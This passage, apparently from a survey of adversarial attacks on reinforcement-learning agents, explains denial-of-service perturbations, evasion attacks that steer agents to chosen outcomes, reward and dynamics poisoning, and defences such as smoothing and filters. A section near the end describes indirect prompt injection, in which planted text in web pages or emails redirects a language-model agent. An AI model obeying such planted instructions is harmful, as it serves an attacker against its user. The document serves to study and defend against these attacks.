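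With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.001, the attack often cut the return by half or more. All three training methods tested produced vulnerable agents, and deep Q-networks were generally the most vulnerable. The attack was weaker, though often still damaging, when the gradient came from a different policy trained for the same game.

Converting the altered frame to an ordinary 8-bit image would remove this perturbation completely, because that format records brightness in steps of about 0.004. The attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers after any such conversion, on their way into the network. A slightly larger change avoids this problem. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked deep Q-networks with ε = 1/255, which is exactly one brightness step, and calculated each perturbation in ten small stages instead of one. The average score in Pong fell from 21, the best possible,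 to −21, the worst. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, which did the most damage for the same total change. In Pong, the best perturbation of this type added a fake ball below the real one. They suggest that paint on a road might similarly confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they did not test this.

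### Attacking only at critical moments

An attack on every frame wastes effort. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can lose the point when the ball is close. For an episode of L steps there are 2ᴸ ways to choose when to attack, far too many to try. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a shortcut that reads the timing from the victim's own policy. At each step they calculated

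c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

and attacked only if c(s) reached a threshold β. The idea is that a well-trained agent has a strong preference when a lot depends on its choice, and is nearly indifferent when little does. For a deep Q-network, they converted the Q-values into probabilities first.

In the investment illustration, the Q-values of 50, 48 and 46 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so c is 0.85. In a quiet market where the three values were 50, 49.9 and 49.8, the probabilities would be 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and c would be 0.07. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would attack in the first market and wait in the second.

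Lin and colleagues' timed attack also pushes the victim towards its least preferred action, whereas Huang and colleagues had only pushed it away from its most preferred one. Across five Atari games, the timed attack reduced the reward as much as an attack on every frame, while altering 25 per cent of the frames on average. In a single Pong episode, a perturbation at step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while one at step 25 had no effect on the score.

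How much timing saves depends on the task. The investment agent faces the same choice in every period, so no period is better to attack than another, and an attacker who skips three periods in four does only a quarter of the damage. The attacker will also waste a perturbation whenever the agent has a strong preference in a situation where nothing is at stake. To calculate c, the attacker needs the agent's action probabilities or Q-values. The same paper describes an attack that lures the agent to a chosen state, which is a form of evasion.

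### The strongest attack

An attacker who always forces the action with the lowest Q-value may not do the most damage, because a Q-value estimates the return if the victim follows its policy undisturbed from the next step on. An attacker who intends to keep attacking should also consider whether an action leads the victim to a state where it is easier to mislead.

Planning of this kind is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues keep the victim's policy π fixed and treat it as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker sees the true state s, and its "action" is to choose which false state ŝ the victim will observe, from a set B(s) of permitted perturbations. Whenever the victim receives a reward, the attacker receives its negative. The victim's return under the best possible attack, V(s), then satisfies

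V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The victim chooses its action a based on the false state ŝ, but the next state s′ and the reward R depend on the true state s. The minimum means that the attacker picks the false state that does the most harm, including all later effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that starting with any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the true worst case.

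That calculation needs a list of all the states, which is impossible for a walking robot. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a second neural network to attack the victim's. This training requires running the victim many times and observing its rewards, but not access to its gradients. The team compared this attack with others on four robots, including Ant, which has four legs, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. One of the other attacks uses the perturbation that changes the victim's action the most. Another estimates the victim's Q-values from its behaviour and pushes it towards actions with low values.

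| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Lowest estimated Q-value | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The last two columns give results for the most damaging of several settings. The attack in the fourth column made Ant and HalfCheetah more or less stop, whereas the learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction, which produced the negative returns. An engineer who had tested Ant only with random noise would have concluded that it loses 7 per cent of its return under attack.

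McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach from observations to the other channels. They split each time step into four stages, at which the attacker may change the state, the observation, the action or the reward. The attacker's payoff can depend in any way on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward. They show that an attacker can compute the best attack in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes the number of states and observations. An agent that sees images has far too many possible observations for this to be practical, so an attacker would have to approximate the best attack.

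Their example is a 10-by-10 grid. The victim starts in one corner and has 20 steps. It receives 1 for each step on which it enters or stays in the opposite corner, and −20 whenever it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible return is 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions near the other two corners, and the victim's usual path crosses one of them. The best attack on the victim's observations lowered the return to −100, equivalent to five steps into lava. Changing its actions lowered the return to −160. Moving the victim itself to other cells did the least harm, although it looks like the most powerful attack. It lowered the return only to 0, because the victim left the lava at once.

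### Policies that withstand an attack

The victim in the grid can avoid all of this damage if it knows which cells are unmonitored and therefore open to attack. McMahan and colleagues computed a policy for such a victim, and it takes a path between the two unsafe regions. Its return under the best attack is 3, the same as with no attacker. Avoiding the attacks doesn't lower the return in this grid because the safe path is the same length as the unsafe one.

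The problem is generally much harder for the defender than for the attacker. If the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. However, McMahan and colleagues give efficient methods for some settings where the victim sees the true state and the attacker can only use other channels.

When observations are open to attack, one approach is to train the policy so that small changes in what it sees cause only small changes in what it does. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that the most an attacker can take from the victim's return is

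α · D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

D is the largest change in the action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and max|R| is the largest reward. The result justifies the training method, but it is a weak guarantee. For the investment agent, with γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 5, α is 910. The agent can lose at most 40 of its return of 50, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about 0.04. An agent that always buys the top-ranked asset has a D of 1 if a permitted perturbation can change which asset ranks first.

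In practice the training worked well. Zhang and colleagues penalised every change in behaviour caused by perturbations within the permitted limits. Their smoothed deep Q-network for Pong kept its perfect score of 21 under the attack that had reduced an ordinary one to −21. Attacking the agent while it trains, a more obvious defence, did badly. When they perturbed half of the training steps, the Hopper agent's return without any attack was only 174.

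A smooth network does not solve the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a grid world agent that uses no neural network and follows the best policy from a simple table. An attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell can make it walk into the same trap again and again. Memory helps, because past observations and actions can reveal the agent's true position. A policy that used this history got close to a perfect reward against the same attacker.

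They then combined the penalty with a network that has memory, and alternated between training the network and training an attacker against it. The next table gives each robot's return without an attack and, after the slash, under the worst attack they found.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Smoothed | Smoothed, with memory and a learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
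| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The combined method gave the best protection for every robot. It can reduce performance when there is no attacker, as it did for Walker2d, which lost 14 per cent of its normal return. Hopper still lost almost half of its return under attack, so these policies reduce the damage but do not prevent it.

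Retraining may be impractical for an agent already in use. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) instead leave the policy unchanged and pass its observations through three filters. Their victim is a deep Q-network that drives a car in a simulator. The first filter adds a little random noise to break up the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct normal observations. The third keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data. The policy receives the average of the three results.

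An attack with the fast gradient sign method cut the car's average reward on a simulated motorway from 30.6 to 5.9 and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. None of the three filters alone raised the reward above 7.2, but the average of all three brought it back to 18.4, with a collision rate of 0.09. In a simpler task with merging traffic, the attack cut the reward from 11.9 to 2.9, and the combined filters brought it back to 11.5.

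These are large gains against one of the weaker attacks. The attacker in the tests also computed each perturbation for the policy without its filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could compute perturbations that survive them. An attacker could also train a network against the filtered agent, as Zhang and colleagues did with their robots, without knowing what the filters are.

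## Evasion: steering a trained agent to a chosen outcome

### One action, one destination or a whole behaviour

A denial-of-service attacker can accept any failure. An evasion attacker needs one particular result, and has to get it from an agent whose policy stays as it was. The possible results differ in how much control they require:

- One action at a chosen moment. The attacker who owns some of B needs the investment agent to buy B on a single day.
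- A chosen end state. The attacker wants a car to stop at a certain address and doesn't mind which way it goes.
- A chosen behaviour throughout an episode, such as driving slowly or always recommending one company's products.

The formula for evasion covers all of these, because the payoff R′ can reward a single action, arrival at the address in time, or every step of the behaviour the attacker wants. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) note in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* that a reward is more flexible than a target state for specifying an attacker's goal, because a reward can also describe a target state.

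Their motivating example is a self-driving vehicle that carries goods from a seaport to a sorting centre. An attacker who diverts it to their own property gains the goods, whereas an attacker who only makes it fail gains nothing directly. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, suggest that an attacker could slow a car at a chosen crossing to cause congestion, steer it towards a particular shop, or make an online store's recommender promote or suppress certain products. All of these cases are hypothetical, as is Nodari's example of an attacker who profits from a portfolio agent's trades. However, Behzadan and Munir wrote in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning was already in commercial use in robotics and portfolio management.

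They also warn that safety training does not remove this risk. Even if a car's policy provably avoids collisions when its sensors are accurate, an attacker who falsifies the sensor data can still make the car crash.

### Why a sequence is harder than one action

To cause a single action, the attacker needs only one successful perturbation, but a specific action may be impossible to cause. In the investment illustration, a forged market indicator of 0.47 makes the agent buy B. Suppose the indicator has no effect on C, whose Q-value stays at 46. Lower readings then raise B's Q-value above 48, and higher readings raise A's above 50, so no reading makes the agent buy C. An attacker who wants the agent to buy C has to forge a different input.

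A destination or a behaviour takes many actions, and each one changes the situation in which the attacker must cause the next. If every forced action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and the plan needs ten of them in a row, the chance of completing it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Over 40 steps the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. To raise it to 70 per cent, an attacker would need to succeed at each step 99.1 per cent of the time.

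In practice, steps are seldom independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. If all ten steps succeed or fail together, perhaps because the starting position decides everything, a 90 per cent success rate per step gives a 90 per cent chance of completing the plan. If exactly one step fails in every episode, and each step is equally likely to fail, the rate per step is still 90 per cent but the plan never works. The success rate for single actions is therefore a poor guide to the success of longer plans without some knowledge of how the failures cluster.

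One source of dependence is that mistakes carry forward. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe how perturbations cascade along a trajectory and can leave an agent in a region it cannot escape. The paper is about attacks that make training too hard, but an evasion attacker has the same problem if a mistake sends the car down a one-way street away from the chosen address.

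The attacker can also learn from earlier steps. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) criticises earlier guarantees that treat each step separately, because an attacker who watches the victim's states and actions can work out its defence and adapt. The multiplication also assumes that every action matters and that the attacker cannot recover from a failure. Often neither is true, and the best-known attack of this kind depends on the attacker being able to recover.

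### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues call it the enchanting attack. It tries to lure an agent from its present state to a target state H steps later. The attacker first plans as though they controlled the agent completely, and then works out how to make the agent follow the plan. One round has four steps:

1. The attacker uses a neural network, trained beforehand on video of the game, to predict the picture on the screen after any given sequence of H actions.
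2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final pictures are closest to the target, and samples new sequences that resemble those. After several repetitions, the sequence that ends closest to the target becomes the plan.
3. The attacker computes a small perturbation of the current observation that makes the agent choose the first action in the plan.
4. The agent acts, the game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the new state.

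If a perturbation fails and the agent takes an unintended action, the attack can still succeed, because in the last step the attacker plans again from the state the agent reached. The prediction network and the planner require no information about the agent, but the attacker needs the agent's network in the third step to compute the perturbation.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games, using agents trained by one of two methods. To avoid hand-picking convenient targets, they let the agent play to a certain point, saved the game, took random actions for H steps, and used the resulting picture as the target. They then restored the saved game, ran the attack, and counted it as a success if the final picture was within a fixed distance of the target. They repeated this from ten points in the episode and for values of H from 1 to 120.

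The attack succeeded within 40 steps more than 70 per cent of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues say this is because both games contain several enemies that move at random, which made the prediction network less accurate. A plan based on a wrong prediction can fail even if the agent takes every planned action.

The 70 per cent figure comes from a fairly favourable test. Every target was reachable, because a sequence of H actions had just led there. An attacker who wants to send a car to a certain address can't be sure that the car can reach it. Random button presses may also leave a player close to where it started, so some targets were probably easy, and it would help to know how often an undisturbed agent ended up equally close. Distance between pictures is also a crude measure of success. The ball in Pong covers only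 a few pixels, so two pictures can be nearly identical even with the ball in different places. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can steer an agent over a short stretch, but weaker evidence that the attacker can pick any destination.

### Making the victim serve another reward

Tretschk and colleagues attack without explicit planning. They place a second neural network in front of the victim's to perturb each observation before the victim acts on it. They train the combined network as a single deep Q-network on a reward the attacker has chosen, but keep the victim's parameters fixed so that only the attacking network learns. Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker for robots, from 2021, is similar, but its reward is always the negative of the victim's.

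The test was again Pong. The victims had learned to win points, and the attacker wanted them to send the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent returned it. The eight victims were three agents that OpenAI had published and five that Tretschk and colleagues had trained. Without an attack, each hit the middle about 100 times in 40,000 frames, because some winning shots go there. Under attack, they hit it as often as agents trained from scratch to aim for the middle, which were poor at winning.

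The limit on the perturbations corresponds to a typical change of 0.017 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Tretschk and colleagues describe the changes as visible but not enough to bother a human player. When they allowed larger changes, the results became more variable, probably because the attacking network's training was unstable.

They compared their method with a frame-by-frame attack, in which a separate policy trained to hit the middle picks an action and the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method to try to make the victim take it. Against the agents they had trained themselves, this attack forced the chosen action on 86 to 95 per cent of attempts and steered the agents about as well as the attacking network did. Against OpenAI's agents, which had trained for longer, it forced the chosen action only 49 to 61 per cent of the time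 and steered them much less well.

The attack could work in Pong with a success rate of 95 per cent per action because most moves matter only when the ball is close to the paddle. If every action had to be right, the same rate would almost certainly lead to failure over thousands of steps. Long behaviours can therefore be easier to cause than multiplying the per-action success rates suggests, as long as the outcome depends on getting most actions right rather than all of them.

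Tretschk and colleagues conclude that an attacker can impose an arbitrary reward, but they tested only one alternative reward. Maximizing it takes much the same skill as maximizing the original, since the agent must reach the ball in either case. Their attacker also needs the victim's gradients during training, control over the victim's input, access to the same game, and a new round of training whenever the owner updates the victim.

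*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an attacking policy that chooses a target action for a driving agent at each step, and a gradient method that searches for a perturbation to cause that action. The attacker's reward favours unsafe actions that lead to a crash over several steps. For continuous actions, the target can also be a range of values. *SEBA* (2025) reports pushing one component of a victim's action into a chosen interval without access to the victim's network.

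### Steering by preference or example

Some behaviours are hard to express as a reward. An attacker who wants a car to drive hesitantly, for example, would have to put a number on hesitation at every moment. The attacker can instead rely on human judgements, as in RAT, an attack from December 2024 that trains three components at the same time. An intention policy learns the wanted behaviour from people's judgements about which behaviour is better. An adversary perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim acts as the intention policy would. A weighting function adjusts how much different states count in the adversary's training. Yamabe and colleagues object that RAT needs white-box access and that its three optimisation procedures require a lot of computation.

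Their own method needs only examples of the behaviour, such as recordings of someone performing it. An attacking network reads the true state and chooses a false observation within the permitted limit, and the victim acts on it. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour under attack from the recorded behaviour. The attacking network earns a reward whenever the discriminator mistakes one for the other. Like Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, the attacking network can be trained without the victim's gradients.

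Yamabe and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. The attacker tried to make each victim do the opposite of the task it had learned, for example closing a window instead of opening it. The attacker could change each component of the observation by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attacker used 20 recorded episodes as examples, although four worked almost as well. The table shows how often the victim completed the attacker's task in 50 episodes.

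| Attacker's task | Random noise | Each step separately, full access | Learned from a reward | Learned from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% |
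| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% |

The two learned attacks each average 58 per cent. The attack that treats each step separately averages 11 per cent, even though it has full access to the victim's network and to a policy that performs the wanted task. It tries to match the wanted action only at the current step, whereas a learned attacker can accept a poor match now to move the arm to a position where the victim will be easier to steer. The step-by-step attack needs no training, but it took 37 seconds of computation per episode. Learning from examples took about six hours on one processor, after which each perturbation needed a single pass through the attacking network.

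In a further experiment, steering raised the victim's return. Yamabe and colleagues trained three walking robots to move at a moderate pace, and the attacker tried to make them go as fast as possible. They compare this to an attacker making a car exceed the speed limit its maker set for safety. The attack that learned from examples raised the one-legged Hopper's return from 1,405 to 3,198, and an attack that learned from the reward raised HalfCheetah's from 2,178 to 4,023. Evasion therefore does not have to lower the victim's return. An owner who monitored only the return would have concluded that these robots were doing unusually well.

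### What the victim cannot do

No attack in the table made an agent open a drawer. An attacker who changes only observations can choose only among the actions that the victim already takes in response to some observation within the limit. Yamabe and colleagues express this by combining the two policies. If ν(ŝ|s) is the probability that the attacker shows the false state ŝ when the true state is s, and π is the victim's policy, the victim's behaviour under attack is

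(π ∘ ν)(a|s) = Σ over ŝ of ν(ŝ|s) π(a|ŝ).

The result is a weighted average of the victim's existing behaviours. If π(a|ŝ) is zero for every permitted ŝ, no attack can produce the action a in that state. If an agent has only ever pushed drawers shut, there may be no observation that makes it grip the handle and pull. An agent trained to open drawers has learned to bring its arm to the front of the drawer, and random noise alone made it close the drawer in 22 per cent of episodes. Yamabe and colleagues attribute failed attacks more generally to a large difference between what the victim normally does and what the attacker wants.

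Partial progress can hide such a failure. In the best attack meant to make the agent open the drawer, the agent earned 1,607 on the attacker's reward, about a third of what an agent built for that task earns, but the drawer never opened. Partial reward is no use to an attacker who needs the drawer open, so reporting only the average reward can make an evasion attack look more successful than it was.

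The starting position matters too. When Yamabe and colleagues reduced the permitted perturbation, the attacks that had worked best, those on windows and drawers, succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others. They suspect that some starting positions require actions the victim rarely takes. An attacker who doesn't need a result on a particular day could avoid those cases by waiting for a better starting position.

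Chance in the environment and in the victim's own choices limits the attacker. Random events in the environment, such as the appearance of enemies in Seaquest, spoil any plan made far in advance. A learned attacker copes better because it responds to what has happened, but it still can't prevent a random event that puts the target out of reach. The victim may also act at random. Suppose the investment agent picks one of its three assets at random in one period out of ten. Even a perfect perturbation then causes the chosen purchase only 93 per cent of the time, because the random pick is the wanted asset in just one case out of three. Ten chosen purchases in a row succeed about half the time. The same randomness costs the agent money when nobody is attacking.

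### Defences that protect the wrong quantity

Many defences for reinforcement-learning agents aim to preserve the victim's return. Certified defences go furthest, proving that the return cannot fall below a certain value under any permitted perturbation. Yamabe and colleagues place the methods of Kumar and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues in this group. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the approach to agents trained to account for risk as well as average return.

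Such a certificate may not stop an evasion attacker. Suppose the investment agent normally returns 50 and is certified to return at least 45. Buying B in the first period reduces the return to 48, and buying B in the first two periods reduces it to 46.2. Both returns satisfy the guarantee, and the attacker needed only one purchase of B. The certificate is still useful because it rules out buying B in every period, which would reduce the return to 30.

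In principle, an owner could certify a different quantity, such as the chance that a car enters a certain district, because the mathematics treats the attacker's payoff like any other reward. But the owner has to know which outcomes to check, and Yamabe and colleagues stress that the defender usually doesn't know the attacker's goal. They also give this as the reason that training against a simulated attacker works badly here. An agent trained against attempts to lower its return has had no practice resisting attempts to make it close a window.

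A defence against unknown goals has to limit the attacker's influence in general. Yamabe and colleagues prove a bound of this type. Let d measure how much a permitted perturbation can change the victim's action probabilities at a step. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities don't change and has no upper limit. If d is the same at every step, and the attacker's payoff per step lies between 0 and some maximum, the attack can add at most

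√(2d)

of the largest total payoff possible, whatever the attacker wants. With d = 0.02, that is 20 per cent. The bound says nothing about an agent that always takes its top-ranked action if a perturbation can change the ranking, because d is then infinite.

The full version of the bound gives early steps more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change at step 20 counts for 12 per cent as much as the same change at the start. Yamabe and colleagues therefore adapted Zhang and colleagues' smoothing penalty, which discourages a policy from reacting to small changes in its observations. Their version is strong at the beginning of an episode and weaker later, which leaves the policy freer to perform its own task. They describe it as the first defence designed for this kind of attack. The next table averages their results over the ten robot tasks. The last column is the victim's return on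 the attacker's task under the most successful of six attacks, so lower is better.

| Training | Own task, no attack | Attacker's task, best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,545 | 3,234 |
| Against a simulated attacker who lowers the return | 4,543 | 2,860 |
| Smoothed equally at every step | 3,510 | 765 |
| Smoothed mainly at early steps | 4,244 | 1,500 |

Practice against the wrong kind of attacker helped little on average, and for opening the faucet it made the agent easier to steer. Both kinds of smoothing helped a great deal. Equal smoothing protected the agent best but reduced its normal return by almost a quarter, compared with about 7 per cent for the early version.

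Early smoothing failed on two tasks, which the averages conceal. When the attacker wanted a drawer closed, the victim still earned 4,860 on the attacker's task, as much as an agent trained to close drawers. Equal smoothing cut this to 4, but the agent's return on its own task fell to less than half. On the handle-pressing task, Yamabe and colleagues list the best attack's score as 1,928 in their summary, but their full results include an attack that reached 4,067. They acknowledge that the method has no certified guarantee. The theorem bounds the attacker's gain only in terms of the trained policy's sensitivity, and the penalty does not ensure that this is small.

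### Steering a language-model agent through what it reads

An attacker can pursue the same objective against an agent built on a language model by planting text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document. If the agent treats part of that text as an instruction, it may do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model only through material it retrieves. It is evasion through the sensor channel, since the attacker seeks a particular outcome, such as a purchase, without changing the agent's policy.

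Steering a language-model agent through a sequence of actions is a different problem, however. In Pong, the attacker has to force one action after another and predict what each will lead to. A language-model agent can pursue a goal by itself, so the attacker needs to succeed only once, at the start, by planting an instruction that replaces the goal. The agent then works out the steps and looks for another way when a button has moved or a page fails to load. Its own competence replaces Lin and colleagues' prediction network and planner. A more capable agent may be better at noticing the manipulation, but if it doesn't notice, it is also better at carrying out the attacker's task.

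Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction in 1 case out of 100, and the attacker places instructions on 100 pages that it will visit. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This attack needs only one attempt to work, whereas the ten-step plan needed all of them to. A filter that stops 99 per cent of planted instructions may therefore give little protection to an agent that reads a great deal. An agent that ignores an instruction once will probably ignore an exact copy of it, so the attempts are not independent, but an attacker can vary the wording.

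The attacker is still limited by what the victim can do, but the limit takes a different form. A robot arm that never learned to pull cannot open a drawer, whereas a language model can write almost any text and use any tool it has, so the practical limit is the set of tools and permissions its owner grants. If a shopping agent needs the user's approval to pay, an attacker who misleads it with planted text still cannot complete a purchase unless the user approves it. Restrictions like this don't depend on recognising the attack, but they make the agent less convenient, and a user who is asked for approval too often may start to agree without reading.

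Another design has the agent fix its plan before it reads any outside material. The material can then fill in details, such as a price or a name, but can't add steps. This blocks an instruction to email a file if the plan never included an email, but a seller can still steer a choice within the plan. If the user wants the best kettle under a certain price, a false product description that contains no instructions can make the agent buy the seller's kettle. An attacker can steer the investment agent in much the same way by forging a price.

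## Poisoning: making the agent learn a chosen policy

### A correct learner with false rewards

A poisoning attacker tampers with what the agent learns and can then leave, whereas an evasion attacker has to keep sending false observations because the agent returns to its own policy when they stop. Poisoning can work even when the victim's learning method is sound, because the method searches for the policy with the highest return under the rewards received. If those rewards are false, that policy can be the one the attacker wants.

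In the investment example, the attacker could make B look better than A by 0.1 by lowering A's recorded gain by 1.05 and raising B's by the same amount. More careful training would not help, because an accurate learner would reliably detect the 0.1 difference and buy B, whereas a sloppy one might miss it and keep buying A.

A real training set would hold many records of each asset, and the agent would average them. With 100 records per asset, the attacker could lower each of A's records by 1.05 and raise each of B's by the same amount, or lower just ten of A's records by 21 each. Both attacks change the records by 210 in total and put B ahead by 0.1. The first leaves every record looking plausible, while the second changes only ten records but turns gains of about 5 into losses of about 16.

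Attackers usually poison an agent to make it keep favouring something, such as an investment or one seller's products in a shop's recommendations. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out that recommenders often take their rewards from clicks, purchases or the time users spend on a page. Anyone who controls enough user accounts therefore supplies part of the reward.

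Soon after the chatbot Tay was released in 2016, a group of Twitter users deliberately taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks. They wanted a kind of behaviour, not a complete policy, so the case fits the definition of poisoning only loosely. But it shows that members of the public will corrupt a learning system if its training data comes from them.

### Reordering the choices in every state

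The investment agent faces the same choice in every period, so the attacker has a single ranking to change. In most tasks an action also affects which state comes next, and the attacker has to allow for later rewards. Ma and colleagues do this through the Q-values. If the victim follows the target policy π† from the next step on, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)),

where P(s′|s, a) is the victim's estimate of how likely action a is to lead from state s to state s′. The required margin can be written as

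Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

in every state s and for every other action a. Both conditions contain only sums and fixed multiples of the unknown numbers, which makes the search for the smallest change to the rewards a convex optimisation problem. A standard solver can therefore find the cheapest attack overall and will not get stuck on one that merely beats similar attacks.

A solution exists for every target policy. The attacker can choose any Q-values and solve the first equation for the rewards that produce them. For example, a reward of (1 − γ)ε for every target action and −γε for every other action gives all target actions a Q-value of ε and all other actions a Q-value of 0. This crude attack replaces all the original rewards, whereas the optimisation finds an attack that changes them less.

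Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying has a Q-value of 10 if the agent always stays. Moving has a Q-value of 9, because the agent earns nothing on that step and can then stay in the other state. The attacker wants the agent to always move, and wants the Q-value of moving to be at least 1 higher than that of staying. The attack that changes the rewards least is to swap them, so that moving earns 1 and staying earns 0 in both states. This also swaps the Q-values, and the agent moves back and forth forever.

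Some changes to the rewards leave the policy unchanged. Reward shaping, which Nodari used to speed up training, would cut the reward for staying from 1 to 0 and the reward for moving from 0 to −1. Both rewards fall by the same amount, so the agent still earns more by staying.

Larger tests suggest that the attack can work with small changes to the rewards. Ma and colleagues measured the size of the changes as the square root of the sum of their squares, and compared it with the same measure for the original rewards. In one grid world, changes of 2.64, or 12 per cent of the original 21.61, made the victim take a different route to its goal. In another, changes of 3 per cent sent it to a different goal. For a simulated vehicle that learned from 400 records, changes of 0.6 per cent were enough to make it drive to a point one unit from its proper destination.

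The vehicle result is less dramatic than it looks, because the poisoned policy responds to position and speed almost exactly as the clean one does, and only the destination differs. An attacker also can't make this kind of vehicle controller learn just any policy, because it can learn only policies that are optimal for some loss of a particular mathematical form.

Ma and colleagues also bound the cost in advance. Let G be the target policy's worst shortfall, meaning the most by which the Q-value of a target action trails the best alternative in any state, plus the margin ε. If the attacker cares about the largest change to any one record, the cheapest attack costs between

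½(1 − γ)G and ½(1 + γ)G.

For the investment agent, G is 50 − 48 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the cost is between about 0.1 and 2.0, and its true value is 1.05. The bounds do not depend on the number of records, so a larger dataset does not require larger individual changes, though it does increase their total.

### Changing what actions lead to

An attacker may be able to change the consequences of the agent's actions instead of its rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a warehouse, where supply and demand determine what happens after each order. An attacker who can influence demand can change those consequences without falsifying any records.

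In the investment illustration, suppose a broker working with the attacker freezes the account for one period after three out of four purchases of A. Each purchase of A still earns 5 but takes up 1.75 periods on average, so buying A earns 2.86 per period, compared with 3 for B. The agent therefore learns to buy B, even though all the gains it observes are genuine.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that attacks on the dynamics, unlike attacks on the rewards, are not always possible. For example, if all states and actions earn the same reward, changing where the actions lead cannot make one policy better than another. They give a sufficient condition for success and construct an attack that leaves the results of the target actions unchanged but makes the other actions lead more often to the worst state. In their simulation of a chain of four states, attacks on the rewards worked for every margin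 they tried, up to 1, while attacks on the dynamics became impossible above 0.85. A longer follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), considers an attacker who can manipulate both the rewards and the dynamics.

For both kinds of attack, Rakhsha and colleagues show that the attacker need only compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in one state. With 100 states and two actions, there are 100 such policies out of 2¹⁰⁰ in total, which would be too many to check. Finding the best attack on the rewards in a problem of that size took less than a second.

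### Paying only for disobedience

If the victim learns while it acts, the attacker has to keep tampering, and the attack that requires the least tampering with a stored dataset may be a poor choice. Rakhsha and colleagues solve this by falsifying only the results of non-target actions.

Suppose the investment agent makes 10,000 purchases while it learns, and under attack it buys A 100 times and B 9,900 times. An attacker who lowers A's reported gain by 1.05 and raises B's by 1.05 falsifies all 10,000 reports, and the changes add up to 10,500. An attacker who reports B's gain truthfully and lowers A's from 5 to 2.9 falsifies 100 reports, and the changes add up to 210. On the earlier dataset of one record per asset, the two totals were equal.

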